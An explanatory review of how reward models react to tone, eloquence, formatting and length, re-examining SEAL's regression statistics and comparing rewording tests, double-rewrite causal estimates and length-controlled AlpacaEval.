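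The pattern across the four sentiment coefficients is more convincing than either p-value. A reward model that scores positive text higher should make new ranking mistakes when the chosen response becomes less positive or the rejected one becomes more positive. The opposite changes would help it rank the pair correctly, so they shouldn't produce new mistakes, and in the table they don't. If a change in tone were just a sign of heavier rewriting, which could cause ranking mistakes for other reasons, those mistakes should appear in all four rows.

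### Checking the odds ratios

Revel and colleagues report that the odds of misranking are multiplied by 1.13 when the chosen response becomes less positive, and by 1.12 in the second significant case. These figures don't match the published tables in several ways.

Two of the problems are minor. The table's coefficients are 0.1169 and 0.0979, which exponentiate to 1.12 and 1.10. The 1.13 seems to come from rounding 0.1169 to 0.12 before exponentiating. Revel and colleagues also describe the second case as a chosen response becoming more positive, but the symbol beside it and the row in the table both refer to the rejected response. The table must be right. Otherwise the model would make more mistakes whether the chosen response became more or less positive, but the coefficient for a chosen response becoming more positive is −0.012.

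A more serious problem is that the standard errors are too small for a logistic regression. In such a regression, the information that one pair provides about a coefficient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the outcome. This is never more than 0.25. The standard error of a coefficient therefore can't be lower than

1 / √(0.25 · n · Var(x))

where n is the number of pairs and Var(x) is the variance of the feature. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the pairs have it. With 1,608 pairs, the lowest possible standard error is 1/√(0.25 × 1,608 × 0.25), or about 0.10. Leaving pairs out or adding other features can only raise it.

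The standard errors printed for the two significant coefficients, 0.073 and 0.065, seem to be about twice the real ones. Dividing the coefficient of 0.117 by its printed standard error of 0.073 gives 1.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, not the published 0.001. Halving the standard error to 0.036 raises the ratio to 3.2, which matches the published p-value. Halving also works for the other coefficient. Revel and colleagues draw error bars of two standard errors elsewhere, so the column probably lists two standard errors instead of one.

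An ordinary linear regression on a 0-or-1 outcome would give values like 0.036. Its standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p) / (n · Var(x))). If 8% of the pairs became misranked and 4% of the chosen responses lost positivity, the linear standard error would be about 0.035 and the logistic one about 0.47.

The regression on all 160,800 pairs shows the same mismatch. Revel and colleagues list a standard error of 0.003 for eloquence in the rejected response. A logistic regression could not give a standard error below 0.011, while a linear one would give about 0.0025, or slightly more with the other features included.

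This matters because a linear coefficient is a change in probability. The 0.117 would mean that a new mistake becomes about 12 percentage points more likely when the chosen response becomes less positive, and the 0.098 would mean an increase of about 10 points when the rejected response becomes more positive. With standard errors of 0.036 and 0.033, the 95% ranges would be roughly 5 to 19 points and 3 to 16 points.

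To see how much this changes the result, suppose an invented baseline in which 8% of pairs with no change in tone become misranked.

| Reading of the 0.117 | Chance of a new mistake | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic coefficient | 8% to 8.9% | 1.12 |
| Linear coefficient | 8% to about 20% | about 2.9 |

The second odds ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.08/0.92), or about 2.9. It depends on the baseline, since the same 12-point rise from 15% to 27% would give an odds ratio of only about 2.1. On any plausible baseline, though, the effect of tone is much larger under the linear reading than in the published odds ratios. The closeness of 1.13 to 1 may therefore be the wrong reason to dismiss SEAL's result.

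All of this comes from checking the published tables, without rerunning the analysis. Revel and colleagues have released their code, which should show which kind of regression they fitted.

### Why eloquence dropped out

Eloquence had a slightly larger imprint than one level of sentiment (0.81 against 0.77), but none of its four coefficients in the rewriting test is close to statistically significant. If the reward model responded to eloquence itself, making rejected responses more eloquent should have caused new mistakes.

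One likely reason is that eloquent responses are probably also longer and more detailed, and the imprint regression has no term for length or detail. Swapping words and rearranging sentences can make a response sound more polished without adding anything. If the reward model was rewarding the extra length or detail, the imprint would be large and the rewriting would have little effect, which is what happened. Nobody has tested this explanation on SEAL's data, but counting the words in each response would be an easy first step.

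The test was also better at detecting some changes than others. When a rejected response gains eloquence, the 95% range, calculated using half of each printed standard error, is −0.07 to 0.04, which rules out an effect as large as the one for sentiment. When a chosen response loses eloquence, the range is −0.08 to 0.14. An effect as large as sentiment's is well within that range, so this result is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of no effect.

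The contrast is a good reason not to treat a feature imprint as a measure of sensitivity. An imprint shows what high-scoring responses have in common. Finding out how eloquence alone affects the score requires changing only the eloquence of a response and scoring it again.

### How far to trust the sentiment result

The labels are the weakest part of the test. Revel and colleagues had two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data and compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's. The models largely agreed about harmlessness and coherence, but for sentiment and eloquence the correlation fell as low as zero. GPT-4 Turbo is by far the strongest of the three, so the disagreement may come from the smaller models' errors. Even so, some of the measured changes in sentiment after rewriting will be GPT-4 Turbo labelling similar text differently. Random errors like these usually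 shrink a coefficient towards zero, so they explain a missing effect better than a significant one.

Revel and colleagues describe the rewriting as a way of adjusting tone, but they never mention tone in their instructions to Mistral 7B, and they ask it to keep the "intensity" of every sentence, which somewhat discourages changing the tone. Any changes in sentiment were accidental and may have come with other changes. If the rewriter dropped an offer of further help from the chosen response, the response would sound less positive but would also be slightly less useful. A warmer version of a refusal might no longer quite be a refusal, and they did not label refusal a second time. The rewriter also has its own stylistic tendencies, a problem that some later studies reduce by rewriting each response twice.

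No one asked people to judge the reworded pairs, so calling a pair "misranked" assumes that the original preference still holds. If a person would also have switched to the response that had become friendlier, the reward model's new ranking matched human preferences. This is plausible, since Arena voters favoured positive answers over neutral ones.

Many pairs in hh-rlhf get almost the same score for both responses, so a small change can reverse their ranking, as in the kettle example. A reversed ranking therefore doesn't show how far the score moved. Even random changes to the scores would lower accuracy somewhat, because the model starts with more pairs ranked correctly than incorrectly, so more can become wrong than right.

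Part of the 3-point drop may also come from memorisation rather than style. The later model learned from the original wording of these pairs, and its accuracy on them is 74%, compared with OpenAssistant's 69% on held-out pairs. If the model had partly memorised the text, you'd expect its accuracy on reworded training pairs to fall between those two figures, and it does, at 71%.

Tone can't explain much of the drop unless it changed often. Even on the linear reading of the coefficients, if 4% of chosen responses became less positive and 4% of rejected ones became more positive, together these shifts would add less than 1 percentage point to the share of newly misranked pairs. Revel and colleagues attribute the drop to shifts in positivity, but the coefficients show only that pairs with such a shift were more likely to be misranked.

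### Newer and larger reward models

Later studies suggest that larger size and better training did not remove reward models' sensitivity to wording. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 paraphrase the prompt and both responses. In other tests, they translated the text into Spanish and back five times, or added neighbouring-key typos to 30% of the words. The table shows how often five of the models still preferred the right response.

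| Reward model | Original | Paraphrased | Translated and back | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90% | 76% | 76% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 75% | 75% | 87% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 83% | 68% | 70% | 66% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 82% | 79% | 90% |

Paraphrasing lowered these models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points, far more than the 3-point drop in SEAL. Noisy labels can't explain much of that, because several of the models ranked about 90% of the original pairs correctly. For four of the five models, a fluent paraphrase lowered accuracy more than a text full of typing errors did.

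The larger drop may partly reflect freer rewriting. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user asks for two species of ocean animal. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and paraphrasing only reverses the order. The rejected response, which lists sharks, whales and dolphins, grows from 8 words to 14 and becomes more polished. A reward model that rewards length or polish would move towards the wrong answer here, even though the facts are the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to keep the meaning, though they found them reasonable in small manual checks.

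Counting reversed rankings gives a lot of weight to near ties. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead measured how far each model's confidence in the better response fell after a change to the text, using the Bradley–Terry probability that this response would win each pair. To test whether the average drop could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the differences many times and counted how often the resulting average was as large as the real one.

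Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on everyday chat and found that replacing key words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of them. The largest effect was 0.45 standard deviations of the change in confidence. They suggest that the models rely more on matching words than on understanding them, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They first describe synonym swaps as changing the style of a response while keeping its meaning, but later list them among the changes that "alter the semantic core" of a response. If some of the swaps did change the meaning, lower confidence was justified in those cases.

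The two studies can also give different impressions of the same model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 lost 15 points of accuracy to paraphrasing in Wu and colleagues' test, but synonyms had no significant effect on it in Zang and colleagues'. The tests used different pairs and different edits, so a reward model that passes one rewording test can still fail another.

Neither study recorded whether the tone changed. The best evidence about sentiment in newer reward models comes from single words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A 2-billion-parameter model put "LOVE" at the top, with "wonder" and "HOPE" close behind, and "massacres" and "ransomware" near the bottom. Across the models, scores varied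 more between positive words than between negative ones.

When the question asks for the greatest thing ever, preferring "love" to "ransomware" isn't a bias. When Christian and colleagues switched to a negatively framed prompt, the asymmetry reversed, and the models distinguished more finely between negative words. So how a reward model treats positive language depends on the question, and a single sentiment coefficient like SEAL's can't show that dependence.

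## How can a test change one feature and leave the rest alone?

Language models rarely change only the tone of a response when asked to. They also fix typos, tidy the layout, make the text longer or shorter, and sometimes change a claim. If a reward model then scores the new version differently, any of these changes could be the reason, which is a weakness of SEAL's single rewrite.

In *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o shorten film reviews and found that it also removed stray HTML tags. When a response took the form of a question, GPT-4o often answered the question instead of rewording it. *RATE* therefore rewrites each response twice and compares the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original's score.

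### The effect to measure

Imagine that every response exists in two versions that match in everything except tone. The average treatment effect of positive tone is the average difference between their scores:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here x is the prompt, y(1) is the version of the response with the feature, y(0) is the version without it, R is the reward model's score, and E is the average over the dataset. The term "treatment" comes from medical trials.

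The effect of removing a feature may differ from the effect of adding it. Taking the warmth out of a birthday message could lower its score a lot, while adding warmth to a legal notice might raise its score very little. Statisticians also calculate the average effect over responses that already have the feature (the effect on the treated, or ATT) and over those that lack it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). In both cases, the effect is the score with the feature minus the score without it. If 40% of responses have the feature, the ATT is 0.6 and the ATU is 0.1, the overall effect is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3.

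Real datasets contain only one version of each response. The naive method subtracts the average score of the negative responses from the average score of the positive ones. The positive responses may also be longer or more accurate, so the difference may not be due to sentiment alone. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, found that such comparisons can be badly biased, because the same words convey both the feature being studied and the response's other features.

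One remedy is to measure the rest of the text and adjust for it statistically. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a trade-off. A crude description of the rest of the text leaves things out, but a more detailed one makes it harder to find texts that match on all of it and still differ in the feature. Rewriting a text creates the matching version directly.

### Rewriting twice

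Suppose a positive response contains typing errors. A language model rewrites it to be negative, then rewrites that version to be positive again.

| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | Negative | No | 0.8 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Positive | No | 1.3 |

Comparing the original with the negative rewrite gives an effect of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. This is too low, because the rewrite lost points for tone but gained some for spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. Neither has typing errors, so spelling no longer affects the comparison.

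A negative response with the same typing errors scores 0.5. Its positive rewrite scores 1.3, and the negative rewrite of that scores 0.8. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect is now 0.8 (1.3 − 0.5), which is too high, while the double-rewrite estimate is again 0.5 (1.3 − 0.8). If a dataset had equal numbers of positive and negative responses, and rewriting helped both equally, the single-rewrite errors would cancel in the overall average, but the separate estimates for adding and removing the feature would still be wrong.

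Reber and colleagues' scores show how much the rewriter itself can affect the result. In ELI5, a dataset of answers to Reddit questions, an answer about the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134 with ArmoRM, an open reward model. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, but when GPT-4o shortened that version again, it still scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.040 points with the single rewrite but 0.011 with the double rewrite, because most of the gain came from GPT-4o's tidier writing.

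The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from this experiment. Their average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few to estimate how much length affects ArmoRM's scores, but in this sample nearly all of the apparent effect came from the rewriting. The extra rewrite is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### When the errors fail to cancel

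Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is unbiased, meaning that its average error is zero, and that it becomes more precise as the dataset grows. To see why, split a response into its tone, the content that the rewriter leaves alone, and the incidental wording that the rewriter may change. The proof assumes that the score is a sum:

R = f(tone, content) + g(wording)

The double rewrite then gives

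f(positive, content) + g(wording of one rewrite) − f(negative, content) − g(wording of the other)

The proof also assumes that the rewriter's incidental changes come from the same distribution whichever way it changes the tone. The two g terms then have the same average, so they cancel on average and leave the effect of tone. The result for any single response can still be very inaccurate.

The assumption about direction fails if, for example, GPT-4o adds an offer of further help whenever it makes a response positive. The two rewrites then differ in helpfulness as well as tone, and the estimate includes both. The assumption also fails when the first rewrite removes something that the second can't restore. In a test of helpfulness, the original response summarised a conversation about treating anxiety and scored 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking", which scored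 0.047. When GPT-4o was told to make this helpful again, its rewrite was a request for more details about pills, which scored 0.040. The estimated value of helpfulness is therefore 0.117 from the single rewrite and −0.007 from the double rewrite, which did much worse. Reber and colleagues didn't give GPT-4o the user's prompt, which they accept could be a problem for a feature like helpfulness.

The other assumption, that the parts of the score add up without interacting, fails if the value of correct spelling depends on tone. In the invented example, correcting the typing errors adds 0.3 to the score of the positive version. Suppose it adds only 0.1 to the negative version, which would therefore have scored 0.7 with the errors left in. The effect of tone on the original, errors included, is then 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, but the double rewrite still gives 0.5 because it measures the effect of tone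 in text that a language model has cleaned up. Although 0.5 isn't the effect on the responses in the dataset, it may be the more useful number if the policy in training writes clean text anyway.

### Tests with known answers

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed cases where they already knew the effect. In one, they used DistilBERT, a small language model, in place of a reward model and had it classify film reviews as positive or negative. Making a review longer should hardly change how positive it is. They started with 9,148 IMDB reviews, in which half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, and resampled them in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

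The naive estimate of the effect of length grew large as the correlation increased. This was inevitable, because by the last step comparing long reviews with short ones was the same as comparing positive ones with negative ones. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

Another test asked whether beginning a review with a vowel affects its score, which it shouldn't. In the ten printed examples, scrambled words such as "aws" for "was" appear only in reviews that begin with a vowel. One of these, about a Jackie Chan film, scored 0.079 with ArmoRM. GPT-4o corrected the spelling, and its two rewrites scored 0.109 and 0.110. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would imply that the opening vowel lowers the score by 0.030, while comparing the two rewrites with each other puts the effect at 0.001. Across the three reviews that begin with a vowel, the average effect is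 −0.021 with single rewrites and almost zero with double ones. The double rewrite was designed for this situation, and it works very well here.

A third test used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score, but it should not depend on which responses the researchers sample. As they sampled responses in which helpfulness and complexity were more correlated, the naive estimate rose. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, with the double rewrite's estimate varying less. This is weaker evidence than the other two tests, because the estimate would also be stable, but wrong, if making a response more helpful always changed some other feature by the same amount.

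Reber and colleagues then applied the method to three reward models used in practice. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive comparison overstated the effect of length. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, whose developers set out to correct biases in FsfairX, no longer rewarded length but had started to penalise complexity. ArmoRM showed little length bias and did not penalise complexity. The choice of method also changed the estimates for sentiment, helpfulness and complexity, often substantially.

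The same procedure works for an AI judge. The researcher shows the judge both rewrites and records its choice instead of subtracting one score from another.

### Is sentiment a surface feature in a film review?

The double rewrite can't correct for a change that is part of the feature itself. Changing the sentiment of a film review, for example, changes its content, because the purpose of a review is to give an opinion. One reviewer calls a film "ridiculous" and dismisses people who say the acting is great. GPT-4o's positive version calls the film "amazing" and dismisses people who say the acting is terrible.

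One reviewer rates a film 2 rather than 1, purely out of kindness, and calls it the worst film of some kind. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating at 2. ArmoRM's score for the review fell from 0.088 to 0.078, then rose to 0.084 when GPT-4o changed the word back. The positive version more likely scored 0.006 points below the version changed back because it contradicts itself than because its sentiment is positive.

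The problem is more serious in chatbot responses, where a claim can be true or false. Reber and colleagues also tested sentiment on hh-rlhf. One response lists what a degree in criminal justice makes someone "able to" do, and GPT-4o made it negative by changing this to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o restored the positive version. The double rewrite method counts the 0.070 gap between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment. But the negative version is also false, since the degree does enable someone to do those things, and a reward model ought to score it lower for that.

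Neutral text causes a different error, because the experiment has only two categories, positive and negative, and many chatbot responses are neither. The researchers had put a response recommending bouillabaisse in the negative category, and it scored 0.100. GPT-4o's positive version called the soup "wonderful" and scored 0.102, so adding enthusiasm made almost no difference. When asked to make the text negative again, GPT-4o called bouillabaisse "a disappointing example of a seafood soup", and the score dropped to 0.051. The double rewrite's estimate of the effect, 0.052, is less accurate than the single rewrite's because the text went from enthusiasm to criticism instead of back to neutral.

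The ten hh-rlhf examples that Reber and colleagues print have an average sentiment effect of 0.020. The degree and soup examples account for about three fifths of that average. Ten examples are too few to show how often such cases occur in the full dataset, but an average like this clearly reflects more than tone.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can be poorly defined in some datasets. They mention a question about folding clothes "so that they're always the same size", which was rewritten as "annoyingly the same size". They say they checked samples by eye to avoid such datasets, but their comparison of single and double rewrites for sentiment still includes hh-rlhf.

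More broadly, they reply that some ambiguity is unavoidable because words like "helpful" and "positive" have no single meaning. They say the instruction to the rewriter defines the feature. For example, "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" is more precise than "more helpful". They recommend writing an instruction, reading the results and revising it until the rewrites change the intended feature.

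That is good advice, but their own instruction for sentiment didn't go far enough. They told GPT-4o to make the response positive or negative and "change *nothing* else", but didn't say whether a judgement counts as part of the sentiment. Telling the model to keep every claim and judgement and change only the warmth would come closer to measuring a surface feature. This would work for a response such as "your total is wrong", which can be friendly or curt, but would leave little to change in a hostile film review. The result also depends on the instruction, so two studies of "sentiment" with different instructions may be measuring different things.

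He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RewardExplainer* that broad features chosen in advance can be too coarse to capture what a reward model responds to. In their method, a language model compares two responses and suggests specific behaviours that might explain the difference in score. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. This guards against some rewriting errors without a double rewrite. If the rewriter improved every text it touched, for example, the score would rise even when the behaviour was removed, so the explanation would fail.

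Most explanations of why a reward model preferred a response fail when tested, so a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for a test. When GPT-4o suggested reasons for the scores of the reward model FsfairX, 46% passed when the rewriter added the behaviour, 44% passed when it removed the behaviour, and 36% passed both tests. He and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the results of such tests, which raised the share passing both to 48%.

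### Changing only the form

Some edits can't change the meaning. Several of the 28 edits in reWordBench follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation marks, so there is no risk of a language model altering the content. The clearest example is the edit to mathematical answers. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, a standard layout in mathematics, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could score well by detecting the box. Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts and left the answers unchanged.

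| Reward model | Original layout | Layouts swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93% | 80% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |
| InternLM2-20B | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 83% |

The correct solution is still correct, so the drop in accuracy is plainly the models' error. Four of these models relied partly on the layout, but InternLM2-20B seems not to have. All the sentiment results are less clear-cut than this one.

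Most of the edits in reWordBench change both responses in the same way. Wu and colleagues chose this design because even a harmless edit can make a response slightly worse. Quotation marks around an answer look odd and might deserve a lower score, but if both answers have them, the ranking should stay the same. However, the test can miss a preference for the edited feature. If a reward model adds 0.5 points for extra spaces, it adds them to both responses, and the difference between the scores doesn't change. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered the ten models' accuracy by at most about 2 points. Yet *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a newer model, Skywork-V2-8B, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing.

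Wu and colleagues added comments to computer programs, which doesn't affect what the programs do. When they added the comment "bad" to every line of both the correct and the incorrect program, the accuracy of GRM-Llama3.2-3B fell from 96% to 90%. When they instead labelled the correct program's lines "bad" and the incorrect program's lines "good", it fell to 10%. A reader might reasonably take "bad" as a warning from the programmer, though, so the comments aren't purely a matter of form.

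Translation is also hard to classify. Zang and colleagues translated responses into another language and found that 22 of 26 reward models became significantly less confident in the better response. The facts should stay the same in translation, but the models may be worse at reading the other language, and someone who asked in English may have little use for either translation.

reWordBench can show that wording affects a ranking, but usually not which feature a model rewards or by how much. RATE estimates the direction and size of an effect, with the risk that the rewriter has changed the content. The two methods therefore complement each other, and for a feature like layout, which a program can change exactly, there is no reason to involve a rewriter.

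Attributing changed rankings to a particular feature also requires a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) put 919 medical questions to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and found that swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of how patients' gender and style of writing affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, while chance alone would produce about six at an uncorrected threshold of 5%. The control can still reveal real effects, since the same method detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

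Their experiments did not involve reward models, but the problem would be the same. Over thousands of responses, random shifts in score average out in RATE's estimates, but not in a count of changed rankings like SEAL's. A study that counts how many rankings change when responses are made more cheerful would need to subtract the number that change when the responses are paraphrased just as heavily without changing their tone.

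## Do reward models favour long answers for what they say or for their length?

Length is harder to isolate than tone or layout because longer answers usually contain more information. This makes it easy to confuse three claims: that reward models score longer answers higher, that longer answers are better, and that extra words raise the score even when they add no information.

Each claim needs different evidence. Checking whether longer responses score higher takes only a reward model and a set of responses. Checking whether they are better requires a measure of quality independent of the reward model, such as human judgement or a known correct answer. Showing that empty words raise the score requires two versions of one answer, with the same content but different lengths. In the kettle example, adding the missing advice about rinsing would make answer B better as well as longer, so its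 score should rise, whereas opening with "Descaling is a task that many households face" would only make it longer.

### The correlation between length and score

Longer answers usually score higher. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that the chosen responses in 14 public preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had GPT-4 answer questions normally, concisely with only the most crucial points, and in detail with every relevant aspect. All ten reward models they tested gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest.

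One of the ten, the OpenAssistant model from SEAL that was not trained on hh-rlhf, gave concise answers an average score of 4.2, normal ones 5.1 and detailed ones 5.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps mean a normal answer would beat a concise one 73% of the time, and a detailed answer would beat a normal one 58% of the time. But the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their length, so the gaps include the value of the extra content.

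A correlation can also mislead if it pools responses to different prompts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Across all the responses in that benchmark, the rank correlation between score and response length was 0.27 for the Skywork model and 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model that was trained on hh-rlhf. However, training only constrains differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so part of a pooled correlation may arise because some prompts need long answers that happen to score high. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

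Even a clear preference for length may do little harm to accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) regressed reward models' choices between two texts on the difference in length. In a test of utilitarian judgements, each extra token raised the log-odds of being chosen by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by between 2 and 4. Yet the models' estimated accuracy at equal length was within 3 percentage points of their actual accuracy, presumably because the right answer was longer about as often as it was shorter.

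### Information or word count?

Hu and colleagues propose that a judge's view of an answer's quality is the sum of two parts. "Desirability" includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy, and tends to grow with length.

In one experiment, GPT-4 judged altered answers against its own normal ones. An answer pasted three times won less than half the time, and long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than normal answers. So GPT-4 didn't favour answers simply for being longer. But answers written under instructions to give more detail won 66% of the time, while those written under instructions to be concise won 16%.

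Longer answers won more often only up to a point. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five length bands and compared them with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words. If the judge had always favoured longer answers, the win rate would not have fallen.

These results make it unlikely that length alone drives the preference, but they don't show how much each part contributes. The entropy measure rose in every band, even the longest, where the win rate fell. It rises whenever someone adds new text, whether that text is a useful exception or fluent filler. Hu and colleagues also didn't measure desirability separately. They infer that the tripled answer was less desirable because it lost. Tripling an answer is also much easier to spot as padding than adding a few needless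 sentences.

In one example, GPT-4 judged two answers to a prompt asking whether a short tweet was offensive. It preferred an answer of roughly 600 words to a much shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one because the question didn't need so much discussion.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Another approach is to leave the answers alone and remove the effect of length with a regression. AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to the model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to estimate what this win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. With the baseline fixed, their regression is

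P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length on one instruction, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The strength of the length effect for this model is φ. The tanh function flattens out, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The last term accounts for the instruction, where γ is its difficulty for the baseline and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

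Dubois and colleagues first estimated γ for each instruction using all the models together. They then fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing results. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities across instructions.

Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and that γ is 0 for some instruction. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.36 and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

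A developer could try to cheat by cutting answers short wherever the model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would remove them. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model before length.

The correction made it much harder to gain by asking a model to write more:

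| Model | Win rate when told to be concise / normal / told to be detailed | After length control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23% / 50% / 64% | 42% / 50% / 52% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9% / 16% / 24% | 18% / 25% / 30% |

It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models that dropped the most places in the ranking were open models tuned with RLHF, which tended to write long answers.

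Like style control in the Arena, this correction also discards the value of any useful content that made an answer longer. Hu and colleagues had 25 people who worked in technology compare GPT-4's answers with the standard reference answers:

| GPT-4's instructions | Chosen by people | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 11% | 16% | 35% |
| Be detailed | 62% | 66% | 54% |
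| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 67% | 70% | 49% |

In all three cases, the raw win rate was much closer to people's choices than the length-controlled one. Length control made concise answers look nearly competitive, even though people rejected almost nine in ten of them. Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B showed the same pattern.

Correcting for length afterwards is reasonable for ranking models, but it can't show whether a particular long answer deserved to win. Hu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the correction is unreliable. The higher correlation with the Arena comes from comparing different models under their usual instructions, whereas this table compares different instructions for one model. Dubois and colleagues tried to make such instructions matter less, because a leaderboard is supposed to rank models rather than prompts.

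Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length range. With this method, people chose the concise answers 30% of the time, up from 11%, and GPT-4's win rates were within about 1 percentage point of the human win rates.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval is still in use. Fein and colleagues (2026) report it, as does *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Newer benchmarks have adopted the idea. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates how scores change with length by running models under different verbosity conditions, then adjusts each response towards a reference length. A response with a safety-critical error keeps its score of zero, however short it is. Changing the length deliberately is better than relying on natural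 variation, but a model told to write more will usually add content as well as words.

### Adding words and keeping the content

Padding a correct solution to a mathematics problem leaves it correct, so length can be varied while the most important part of the content stays fixed. Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 100 times. For each problem, they picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be more verbose, at an average of 477 words. The table shows how often three of the reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one.

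| Reward model | Original correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa v2 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The OpenAssistant model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but looked quite accurate when the correct solution was almost three times as long as the incorrect one. A benchmark in which correct answers tend to be longer would make this model seem far better than it is. This model is also the later of the two in SEAL, so its reward for eloquence there is more likely to have been partly a reward for length.

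The two newer models instead favoured shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose responses, and Fein and colleagues describe the result as overcorrection. The AllenAI model preferred a wrong solution to a padded correct one 44% of the time. A small penalty for padding would be reasonable, since most people would rather read 171 words than 477, but a correct solution is still better than a wrong one even when it is padded.

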